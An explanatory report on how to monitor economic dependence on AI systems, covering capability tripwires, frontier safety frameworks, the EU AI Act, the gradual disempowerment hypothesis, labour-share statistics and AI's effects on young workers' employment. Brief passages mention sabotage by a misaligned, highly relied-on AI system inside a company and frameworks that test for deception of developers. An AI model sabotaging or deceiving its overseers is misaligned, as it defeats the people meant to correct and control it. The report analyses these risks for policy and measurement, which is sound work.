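# Monitoring economic dependence on automated systems without fixed thresholds

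## Why would tests of single AI systems miss a slow build-up of dependence?

Economic dependence on automated systems means the output or services an economy would lose without them, and how long the loss would last. An automated system here is software or a machine that does a task with little or no human action. This kind of dependence is old. No modern bank, for example, could settle its accounts by hand. In the last few years, the range of work involved has widened. AI models, and the agents that developers build from them for multi-step tasks, now do clerical, analytical and advisory work that used to need a person.

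Safety rules for AI mostly apply to one model at a time. A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and adds protections if it finds any. But dependence builds up through many purchases and staffing decisions, each sensible for the firm or office that makes it.

This section distinguishes five terms that people often use interchangeably. Suppose that a firm of 400 people hands most of the work of its four payroll clerks to an AI system. *Adoption* is whether the firm uses the system, and how often. *Exposure* is the share of the clerks' tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not the firm has bought any. *Dependence* is how many people would go unpaid, and for how many days, if the system went down when payroll is due. *Capacity* is what the firm can fall back on, meaning clerks who can still calculate overtime and tax without the system, written procedures, and records that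 a person can read. *Influence* is whether people can change what happens, for instance whether an underpaid worker can get a correction or the owner can alter the bonus rule.

Adoption, dependence, capacity and influence can change separately. A firm that runs the system alongside its clerks for a year has adopted it but hardly depends on it. Three years later, two clerks have retired and two have moved to sales. Adoption has not changed, but the firm depends on the system more and has little capacity left to do the work without it. The owner may still have as much influence as before, since she can change the bonus rule with one instruction, or she may have lost some if nobody in the firm still understands the rules well enough to notice a mistake. A survey that asks firms whether they use AI would not detect any of these changes.

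### How a tripwire works

A tripwire, or fixed threshold, is a level set in advance that triggers a planned response when crossed. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes tripwires as part of "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place and, if necessary, delay deployment or development until it does. In practice, the developer names a capability that could lead to catastrophe, tests new models for it, and applies the agreed safeguards when a model crosses the threshold.

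Most of the tests are much easier than the capability they stand for. A developer might test whether a model can answer questions about biological weapons, a far simpler task than guiding an amateur through making one. Such a test is reassuring only while models fail it. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could in principle run. For example, the model might have to walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If the model succeeds, no practical test remains that could rule out the danger, and the developer should act as though it is real.

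Tripwires can lead a company to hold up its own work, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that, after internal evaluations of Astra, a model then in development, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described the company's response. OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met the new standard. It had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, which it attributed both to Astra and to a separate security incident.

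Tests of a single AI system would miss a slow build-up of dependence because they don't measure how many firms use the system or how many people could step in if it failed. Karnofsky's criteria for a good tripwire help show the problem. The capability should connect to a plausible threat, call for mitigations that are hard to put in place, and perhaps emerge soon. It should carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Its description should also make clear to a tester what the limit eval would be. A long failure of payroll systems across a large economy could plausibly do damage on that scale, but no laboratory task that a model passes or fails could show that ten thousand firms have let their clerks go. A payroll model gets the same test scores whether one firm uses it or ten thousand do.

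Karnofsky also discounts threats that society would counter once it recognized them. His example is fraud. After the first AI-assisted incidents, banks would spend more on detection, and the danger would shrink before it did too much harm. This reasoning is reasonable for fraud but works less well for dependence, which may produce no early incident to react to. For example, an automated payroll system may pay everyone on time every month until it first fails.

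### What the current frameworks test for

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. The most common threats were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some companies added persuasion, self-replication or deception of the developer, but none listed economic dependence.

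The policies have changed since, but not in that direction. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August it promised to revise the framework, with the emphasis on monitoring, alignment and security. Of the familiar threats, mass persuasion comes closest to a loss of human influence, and the companies treat it differently. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, while METR found in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's framework included harmful manipulation.

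Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, comes closest to addressing this subject. Its table is headed "capability or usage threshold", and one row concerns AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets. That row addresses the risk of sabotage by a misaligned system inside an AI company, or later a government, that uses its position to raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Reliance matters there because it gives such a system the opportunity to do harm, so even universal reliance on a system that never misbehaved would raise no concern under that row.

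Another row covers automated research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably involve automation. The same wording could be adapted to other trades, such as "could replace all payroll clerks at competitive cost". This seems to me the best available attempt at a capability threshold for dependence, but it would mark when replacement became possible, which is a measure of exposure rather than dependence. Firms might take fifteen years to replace their workers, or never do so, and in either case the threshold would be crossed once, at the start, and would not track any later change.

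These thresholds have also changed over time. Anthropic's (2026) version history and the July text together show nine versions of the policy since September 2023. A revision in April 2026 clarified the threshold for automated research, and one in May changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The consequences of reaching a threshold have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace of development.

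None of this makes the frameworks unsuited to their intended purpose. Anthropic describes its framework as a plan for catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, prefers capability thresholds because developers can measure capabilities more easily than risk. But it warns that these thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release.

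### The European compute threshold

The EU's AI Act starts from a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has the relevant "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The main advantage of this threshold is that it is easy to check.

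*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that, besides the threshold, the Act's definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the Union market and harm that can spread at scale. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using a longer list of criteria in an annex. But the definition ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues think this is a mistake, because the Act may overlook smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure while covering very large models that few institutions use. A small payroll model installed by half the employers in a country would be an example of a system the Act may overlook.

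They also describe how an older model can lose its systemic status when better ones appear, even if nobody has stopped using it, because the status depends on comparison with the most advanced models of the day. This is backwards for tracking dependence, since firms often keep old systems precisely because they have become too hard to replace.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, has a more promising kind of threshold. It reserves its heaviest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. A threshold based on reach would cover a small model with many users. But wide adoption doesn't establish dependence, since all 45 million users may be able to replace a service by the next morning. Hacker and colleagues are mainly concerned with failures that spread, such as discrimination at scale or false output, and less with a gradual loss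 of human capacity, so their criticism supports only part of the case here. They also accept that a legislator may want a clear threshold for practical reasons, such as sparing small companies.

### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what a slow build-up might lead to. It presents the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements of human work by AI, without a sudden takeover, and that the loss could become irreversible.

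Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They put more weight on a less visible reason, which is that both need human labour and thought to run. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep their cooperation, and a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI replaces the workers, both kinds of control weaken, and any firm or country that holds back is at a competitive disadvantage. Losses of control in one area then lead to losses in others, as when companies that profit from automation spend the proceeds on lobbying. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, so those skills could start to decline before adoption has risen much.

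Each AI system may do exactly what its user asked, so an evaluator who examined them one by one would find nothing wrong. The hypothesis still rests on incentives and historical parallels, mainly with oil states that need little from their taxpayers, rather than on a measured trend. Whether less human input means less human influence is open to dispute.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay prosperous, and may grow richer through capital ownership or state transfers, but their share of economic influence shrinks. Growth figures could be excellent throughout. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally wealthy economy, for example because AI-run activity has priced them out of land and energy. Monitoring living standards, which governments watch most closely, would reveal only the absolute kind.

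They propose to track human influence in each domain:

| Domain | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Economic | Labour's share of GDP; a separate AI share of GDP; the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI; the scale of unsupervised AI spending; the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
| Cultural | The proportion of widely consumed content made mainly by people or by AI; how common and how deep human–AI relationships are; changes in how culture passes between people; tests of AI's emotional and persuasive power |
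| Political | The complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security forces; how well democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

The payroll firm example shows a gap in the list of metrics. Several measure adoption and a few come close to measuring influence, but almost none measures what would stop if the systems went away, or whether anyone could still do the work. Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge the deeper difficulty that many of these systems have no outside reference point against which to measure how well they serve people.

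"Gradual Disempowerment" lists among its research priorities finding the "key thresholds or tipping points" past which human influence is critically compromised. The choice of threshold matters because a limit on annual change can miss a large cumulative decline. Suppose that the human share of some class of decisions, such as pay awards, falls by 3% a year, and that a regulator has promised to step in if it ever falls by more than 5% in a single year. After 20 years the share is 0.97²⁰, or about 54% of its starting level, and the regulator has never stepped in. The yearly drop also shrinks, from 3 percentage points of the original level in the first year to about 1.7 in the twentieth, so an official who looked only at annual changes might think the problem was easing. A steady fall of exactly 5% a year would also stay within the rule, and would leave about 36% after 20 years.

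A limit on the level would have caught the decline in the tenth year, if the regulator had compared each year with the starting point and promised to act below 75%. The annual rule fails because its baseline falls along with the series. But to set a limit on the level, the regulator would need a reason to choose 75% over 60%, and Kulveit and colleagues ask where the tipping points lie without claiming to know.

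## What do national accounts say about the human share of the economy?

Labour's share of GDP is the first economic metric on Kulveit and colleagues' list, and unlike most of the others it has a long official record. The *labour share* is the part of an economy's income that people receive for their work, including employers' contributions to pensions and insurance. The *capital share* is the part that goes to owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets. If an economy earns 100 and pays 60 of it for work, the labour share is 60% and, leaving aside taxes on production, the capital share is 40%. Statistical offices calculate both from the national accounts, which record what an economy produces and who receives the income.

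The labour share would probably fall if automated systems took over human work on a large scale. But it had already fallen in many countries before generative AI existed, and the size of that fall depends a good deal on the method used to measure it.

### How automation moves the labour share

Economists often explain the link with the task model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Chen (2026) sets out and extends in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. The model divides production into many tasks. For each task, a firm uses a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. When machines become good and cheap enough to take over a task, the income from it shifts from the worker to the machine's owner. Economists call this displacement. The opposite effect, reinstatement, comes from new tasks that need people, such as checking the output of an AI system.

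Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each taking an equal share of spending, and people do 60 of them. The labour share is 60%. If machines take over ten of the human tasks, it falls to 50%. Adding ten new human tasks would raise it only to 54.5% (60 out of 110), because new tasks also increase the total. Returning to 60% would take 25 new human tasks (75 out of 125). Output may have grown a great deal by then, so workers could be earning more than before from a smaller share. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

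The equal slices are a strong assumption. If machines make the tasks they do very cheap and customers still need the tasks people do, spending may shift towards people and the labour share may rise. Whether the share rises or falls depends on how easily one input can replace another (the elasticity of substitution).

As Chen reports, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks have roughly offset automation over long periods. Chen gives three reasons why generative AI might end this balance. AI may improve faster than schools, employers and regulators can adapt. It automates cognitive work, where new human tasks have mostly appeared. Each further advance in AI may also create fewer new tasks than the last. The third reason is an assumption of Chen's model rather than a finding, and Chen calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast. The most pessimistic case, in which the labour share falls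 to zero in a finite time, is poorly supported because faster displacement makes the labour share more stable in the proof as printed, which is the opposite of what the result requires.

Chen's list of ways the labour share can fall is more useful for monitoring. Employers may lay people off, pay them less, or stop hiring. A hiring freeze is the hardest to notice because the jobs never appear. The labour share should eventually fall in all three cases, but it can't show which is happening.

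### The American record

The US quarterly series on the labour share goes back to 1947. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the share at 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), the bureau's November figure for the third quarter was 53.0%, also the lowest on record.

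Both statements can be true because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises past quarters as better data come in. The bureau first put the labor share for the fourth quarter of 2025 at 53.8%, then a record low, and its first figure for the following quarter was a "record low" of 54.1%. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reports that when reporters asked about the lower earlier figure, the bureau replied that it had revised it. The bureau's September notice, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026), lowered the second-quarter figure slightly, and the November release then implied a move back up.

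| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 53.8% | 54.1% or more, by implication |
| Q1 2026 | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| Q2 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8%, then 53.0% or more, by implication |
| Q3 2026 | 53.0% | none yet |

These revisions are large relative to the trend. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the series from a peak of 66.2% at the end of 1960. It has since fallen 13.2 points to 53.0% in 66 years, an average of 0.2 points a year. The revision to the first quarter of 2026 was 0.4 points, equal to two years of average decline, so we can learn very little from a new record low in a single quarter.

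The fall was also uneven, which the average does not show. The share was about 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, cites 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000, from an older edition of the data. Since 2010 it has mostly stayed between 54% and 57%, as Phillips shows. Differences between editions make the comparison inexact, but the American labour share seems to have fallen only slightly in the half century before 2000 and then by about seven points or more in the following decade.

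That timing limits how much of the fall generative AI could have caused. The share had already lost about 9 of the 13.2 points by the time it settled below 57%, and ChatGPT didn't appear until November 2022. The remaining 4 points or so reflect the combined effect of everything since 2010, including the pandemic and the inflation that followed.

### Prices, pay and productivity

Even the recent fall in the labour share came in large part from rising prices. The labour share is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' August figures, unit labour costs rose at an annual rate of 1.3% in the second quarter of 2026, while the price of output rose at 7.0%. Over one quarter, those two rates alone would lower a labour share of 53.7% to about 53.0%, which accounts for nearly all of the published fall.

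Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) linked the drop to a productivity boom in which output was outpacing wages. The link is weak for that quarter because productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.4%, while prices rose 4.3 points faster than hourly pay. The bureau later raised its productivity figure to 2.1%, which would still be smaller than the gap between price and pay growth.

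The productivity explanation has more support over a full year. In the business sector, including farms, output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the second quarter, while prices rose only 1.1 percentage points more than hourly pay. AI may have contributed to that productivity growth. Even so, total hours worked rose by 0.4% over the same year, so American businesses used slightly more labor while paying a smaller share of their income for it.

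### Other countries and other causes

Elsewhere, labour costs have generally outpaced profits. The OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich countries, reports that unit labour costs rose faster than unit profits in most of them between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Wages there were still catching up after the inflation of 2021 and 2022, when profits contributed an unusually large part of the price rises. Firms in most of these countries can buy the same AI models as American firms, so a general effect of AI on the labour share should have appeared in other countries too. The effect may have appeared first in the United States because American firms have gone further in using AI, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found. If so, other countries may follow later.

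Over longer periods, the labour share has fallen in many countries, but not all. *Decoupling of wages from productivity*, an OECD paper, found that it had fallen over two decades in about two thirds of the countries covered. The decline contributed less to the gap between pay and productivity when the analysis left out sectors where commodity and asset prices drive the labour share. *Labour share developments over the past two decades* found significant declines in about half of OECD countries. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) reported global estimates from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's agency for work, that labour income had grown by 53% and productivity by 58%. A gap of that size would lower a labour share of 55% to a little over 53%.

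Several studies from before the present wave of AI examined why labour's share of income fell. *Capital's Grabbing Hand* covered 20 business industries in 25 OECD countries over up to 28 years. Productivity growth and increases in capital accounted for as much as 80% of the fall within industries, and privatisation, foreign competition and offshoring accounted for part of the rest. The study used productivity growth as a stand-in for labour-replacing technology, which it acknowledged was imprecise. Another OECD paper, also called *Labour share developments over the past two decades*, points to technological progress in producing investment goods, global supply chains, and "superstar" firms that win market share while paying out little of their income in wages.

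The machines and software of past decades may therefore have caused much of the earlier fall. That history is relevant to tracking dependence on automated systems of every kind, but it's a poor guide to the effect of AI. The superstar paper found that technology had reduced the labour share much less where workers were highly skilled, and those are the workers whose tasks the new models can now attempt.

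### Why the measures disagree

Two economists can start from the same raw data and disagree about whether the labour share has fallen at all, mostly because of four choices about how to measure it.

To measure labour's share of the economy, statisticians have to divide self-employed people's income between labour and capital. A plumber who works alone, for example, earns a single income that includes both pay for her work and a return on her van and tools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that she earns the same hourly pay as employees in her sector. If they get $40 an hour and she works 2,000 hours, it counts $80,000 as labour income. If her business makes $100,000, the other $20,000 is capital income, and if it makes only $60,000, her capital income is minus $20,000. Counting all of her income as profit, or all of it as pay, would give a different labour share and, in a country where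 people are leaving self-employment for jobs, a different trend. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the ILO's series also estimates a labour part for the self-employed. The series covers 2004 to 2025, but the underlying estimates are dated May 2025, so the last value can't be based on a full year of accounts.

Depreciation, the wearing out of equipment, matters more as firms buy more computers. GDP includes output that only replaces worn-out capital and makes nobody richer. Take an economy that produces 100, pays 55 for work and loses 15 to depreciation. Labour's share is 55% of gross output and 64.7% of net output, which is what remains after depreciation. Some years later, the economy still produces 100 but pays 53 for work and loses 18 to depreciation, because it owns more equipment that wears out fast. The gross share has fallen by two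 points, but the net share has barely changed, at 64.6%.

National accountants treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves and count this imputed rent as income from capital. If rents rise faster than other prices, the labour share of GDP falls even if nothing has changed in any workplace. The American series avoids this problem by leaving out owner-occupied housing, but it also leaves out general government and non-profit institutions, and covers about 76% of GDP. News reports are therefore wrong to call it labour's share of GDP. The difference matters here because the figure wouldn't change if a government department replaced half its staff with AI systems.

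The last choice is whether to treat software purchases as a running cost, like electricity, or as investment. Running costs are subtracted from the buyer's output, but investment isn't, and the additional income goes to capital. Suppose firms produce 100 after all running costs, including software, and pay 65 in wages. If software is treated as a running cost, the labour share is 65% however much software they buy. If it is treated as investment, the share falls from 64.4% (65 out of 101) when they buy 1 unit of software to 60.2% (65 out of 108) when they buy 8, although wages are unchanged.

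Which of these methods is best depends on the purpose. The net share is better for judging how workers are doing compared with owners, since owners can't spend depreciation. Monitoring dependence calls for the gross share as well, because an economy that must replace its computers every few years to keep running depends on them, whether or not anyone profits. Publishing both would show how much of a fall in the share comes from depreciation.

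### Could the accounts show an AI share of GDP?

Kulveit and colleagues also propose a separate AI share of GDP, to show directly how much of the economy's income comes from AI. National accounts have no line for this share, and the example of the payroll firm in the previous section shows why.

Suppose the four clerks cost the firm $240,000 a year and the AI system replacing them costs $60,000 in subscriptions. National accounts record this replacement differently depending on what happens to prices and where the AI company is based. If prices stay the same, GDP doesn't change. The AI company receives $60,000 and the payroll firm's profit rises by $180,000. One could argue that AI's contribution is $60,000, which is what its seller earns, or $240,000, which is what people used to earn for the same work. If competitors buy the system too and the firm has to cut its prices by a total of $180,000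 a year, the saving goes to customers instead of to profit. If the AI company is foreign, the subscription is an import and isn't counted in GDP.

National accountants sort income by industry and by type, such as pay or profit, and AI is neither an industry nor a type of income. The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international manual for these statistics, treats AI as a kind of computer software. That may in time give a better count of what firms invest in AI, but this amount can be far from the income the systems generate. It would also leave out the payroll firm, since a monthly subscription is a running cost, not an investment.

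Comparing the labour share in industries that use a lot of AI with the share in those that use little would be an indirect approach, but British data can't yet support it. The ONS (2026), the national statistical office, explained in May that its pay figures by industry are measurements only up to 2023. For later years, it applies the growth rate of pay across the whole economy to each industry. If AI had halved the wage bill of British accountancy firms since 2023, the industry figures would barely show it.

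Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) provides the nearest substitutes, using American data on the stock of capital. Information-processing equipment, mainly computers and similar devices, fell as a share of the value of all business equipment from 2000 until 2015 and has since returned to its level of the early 2000s. Software and research together have long made up a growing share of business assets, and still do. Both measures include much that is unrelated to AI.

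### Following a dollar down the supply chain

A firm's own labour share can also be misleading, because a firm with few workers, such as a chip factory, may buy from suppliers that employ many. The *network-adjusted capital share* corrects for this by measuring how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital, both at the firm and at all its direct and indirect suppliers.

Take an economy with two sectors. Of each dollar that chip makers receive, 40 cents go to capital, 30 cents to labour and 30 cents to power companies. Power companies pay 50 cents to capital, 20 cents to labour and 30 cents to chip makers. If *c* is the network-adjusted share for chips and *p* the one for power, then:

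*c* = 0.40 + 0.30 *p*

*p* = 0.50 + 0.30 *c*

Putting the second equation into the first gives *c* = 0.55 + 0.09 *c*, so *c* = 0.55 / 0.91, or 60.4%, and *p* is 68.1%. Following the dollar through each round of payments gives the same value for *c*. Chip makers' own capital takes 40 cents. Power companies receive 30 cents, of which 15 cents goes to their capital and 9 cents goes back to the chip makers. The chip makers' capital takes 3.6 cents of that, and the payments continue in smaller amounts as the total going to capital approaches 60.4 cents. A statistical office does the same calculation for hundreds of industries, using a table of who buys from whom.

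If the chip makers automated completely, the 30 cents they paid to labour would go to capital. Their network-adjusted share would rise to only 93.4%, because the power companies would still employ people. The share reaches 100% only when no supplier anywhere in the chain pays for labour. Machines could then, in principle, produce more machines without human work, which is why the Stanford economists track the share. Its advantage for a study of dependence is that a firm can't change it just by moving its staff to a contractor.

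In its July 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and that the highest share in any sector was flat and below its peak from earlier this century. The ordinary capital share, by contrast, continued its long rise. The lab counts that rise as strong evidence of a transformation because its method credits persistent trends, but it sees no decisive evidence in its 12 indicators taken together. Capital is getting more of the country's income, as it was before generative AI, but there is no sign yet that the computer-making industry is using less human work.

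### What an income share leaves out

Suppose the payroll firm keeps its additional $180,000 of profit. The capital share rises by the same amount whether a pension fund owns the firm, in which case much of the money may go to retired clerks, or one founder owns it and gets it all. The capital share also does not show who makes the decisions. Members of the pension fund may have no vote in how the firm is run, while the founder can reverse the automation tomorrow.

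The labour share also combines the pay of very different workers. A chief executive's salary counts as labour income just as a clerk's does, so a company that dismissed 50 clerks and doubled the pay of a few AI engineers could keep its labour share unchanged. A milder version of this has happened on a larger scale. *Decoupling of wages from productivity* found that typical workers' pay had grown more slowly than productivity, partly because the labour share had dropped and partly because median pay had grown more slowly than average pay.

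Income shares are least useful for measuring dependence, because they measure what an input costs, not what would happen without it. Suppose a firm uses an AI system to run payroll for 400 employees who each earn $60,000 a year. The system costs $60,000 a year, or 0.25% of the firm's $24 million wage bill. If it fails on a monthly payday and nobody can do the work by hand, $2 million in pay will be late. If the AI company then halves its price to keep the customer, the income that goes to AI will also halve, but the firm will depend on the system as much as before.

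## What do data on AI use and employment show?

Researchers survey firms and workers about their use of AI, study what users ask the systems to do, and track employment in jobs that AI could affect. They use these data to study which firms have handed work to AI and what happened to the people who used to do that work, because income shares can't show either.

### Asking firms and workers

Most surveys ask only whether a firm uses AI, so they would miss the payroll firm's growing reliance on its system. The answers also depend on the wording. The US Census Bureau reworded its question about firms' use of AI in November 2025, so the answers from before and after that date don't form one series. A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write its adverts would answer no if asked whether it uses AI to produce goods, but yes if asked whether it uses AI anywhere in the business. A statistical office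 can reduce this problem by asking the same firms both questions for a few months. If 10% say yes to the old question and 15% to the new one, multiplying the old figures by 1.5 roughly links the two series. The adjustment is less reliable for older figures, because the uses that only the new question captures may have been much rarer two years earlier.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which collects results from several surveys, found that reported use of AI at work has mostly risen, although some recent surveys show a fall. In a survey across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, firms expected to use more AI within three years for every purpose except generating text.

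Many more Danish workers in occupations highly exposed to chatbots have used one at work than use one every day. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 such occupations, including accountants, office clerks and teachers. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work, but only about 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and offered training, 93% had used one, 28% used one daily, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. If a survey had asked this last group only whether they had ever used a chatbot, adoption would have looked almost complete, even though most did not use one daily.

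*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, put the average saving even lower, at 2.8% of users' working hours, or about one hour in a 37-hour week. Controlled experiments in some of the same occupations have often found gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard think the experiments concentrated on the jobs that gain most, and that many real workplaces lack the favourable conditions of an experiment. Their figures are about two years old and cover chatbots rather than agents, so they are a poor guide to how much time AI saves today.

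### What users hand over

AI companies keep records of what people do with their systems, while surveys rely on users, who may not remember accurately. Anthropic publishes some of its records as the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts requests to its Claude models by task and links the tasks to occupations. The index separates automation, in which the user hands over a task, from augmentation, in which the user works on it with the system. For example, it is automation when a clerk uploads a month of time sheets and asks for finished payslips, and augmentation when she asks why one overtime figure looks wrong and then corrects it herself.

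The distinction between automation and augmentation is useful for tracking dependence, because a person who hands over a whole task gets less practice at it. But automation's share of requests can fall while the number of tasks handed over rises. If automation falls from 50% of 100 requests to 40% of 300 requests, augmentation has the larger share, but users hand over 120 tasks instead of 50.

The index's coverage has also changed. According to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the March 2025 release covered only Anthropic's consumer applications, while the releases from September 2025 to April 2026 also cover requests that other companies' software sends to Claude. Software probably hands over whole tasks more often than people typing questions do, so the automation share could rise between releases even if no user changed their habits.

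Data from one supplier have other limits. If a large employer moved from Claude to a rival model, the index would show less AI use in that employer's occupations, even if the employer was using more. Claude also sorts the requests into automation and augmentation, so a new version could sort the same requests differently. For some occupations, the records hold too few requests to measure anything. The records also end when Claude delivers its answer, so they don't show whether the clerk checked the payslips before she sent them out.

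### Grading how much the system does alone

A finer measure would grade how much of a task the system does without help. In payroll, the lowest grade might go to a system that answers a clerk's questions. A higher grade would go to one that drafts the monthly pay run for the clerk to check line by line, and a still higher grade to one that runs the payroll and refers only unusual cases to the clerk. The highest grade would go to a system that runs the whole payroll without human oversight.

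Anthropic applies a measure of this kind to its own AI research, grading how much of the work Claude "leads". This is closer to a measure of dependence than an adoption rate is. It is also relevant to the company's threshold for automated research, described in the first section, because it concerns what the models do in practice and not only what they could do.

Anthropic is rating its own work, done with its own product, which weakens the figure. The company could benefit from a high figure, which advertises the product, or from a low one, which may reassure regulators. Careful raters could also disagree about who "leads" a task, for example when a researcher chooses the question, Claude runs the experiments and the researcher rejects half the results. Having outside raters grade a random sample of the same tasks would show how much the result depends on the rater. Even a reliable figure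 would describe only one company, whose staff know the tool unusually well.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If firms are replacing people with AI, payrolls should eventually show it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks employment at 25,000 American firms using records from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. The sample is *balanced*: it includes only firms with ADP records for the whole five years to April 2026, because a firm that switched payroll companies would otherwise look like one that had dismissed its entire staff. The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by their exposure to AI, divides them into five groups, and tracks employment in each group by age.

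Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the group most exposed to AI since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed group. Across all ages the difference is modest, with employment growing by 1.1% a year in the most exposed group and 2.0% in the least exposed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed a similar sample up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study emphasised a different measure, which adjusted for events at each firm and gave 13% and then 16%, so the headline figures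 from different versions can't be used to track a trend. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Firms produced this gap by hiring less, not by dismissing more people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. This resembles the hiring freeze on Chen's list of ways the labour share can fall. Hiring fewer young workers may also leave fewer experienced staff in the 2030s.

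The type of AI use seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using the Anthropic index and found that those with more automation had lost more young workers. When automation was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between occupations), the change in young workers' employment was about 10 percentage points worse, and this link weakened steadily with age. Augmentation had no clear link with young people's employment and a small positive one for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard these results as their most direct evidence of how AI might be causing the gap, although the results rely on one supplier's records and share their weaknesses.

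The employment gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI may now be widening more slowly among young workers. In the October 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, young women's employment fell over the previous year by 5.4% in the most exposed jobs and 3.6% in the least exposed. That difference of 1.8 percentage points is smaller than the average of 5.8 points a year since November 2022. Among young men, the difference was 4.2 points, compared with an average of 5.2. The least exposed jobs made up only 6.4% of all employment in the sample in 2022, so their yearly figures may be erratic.

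### How much of the gap could have other causes?

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI. For example, they employ more graduates, and more of their work can be done from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences. The table shows how many percentage points worse employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026.

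| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

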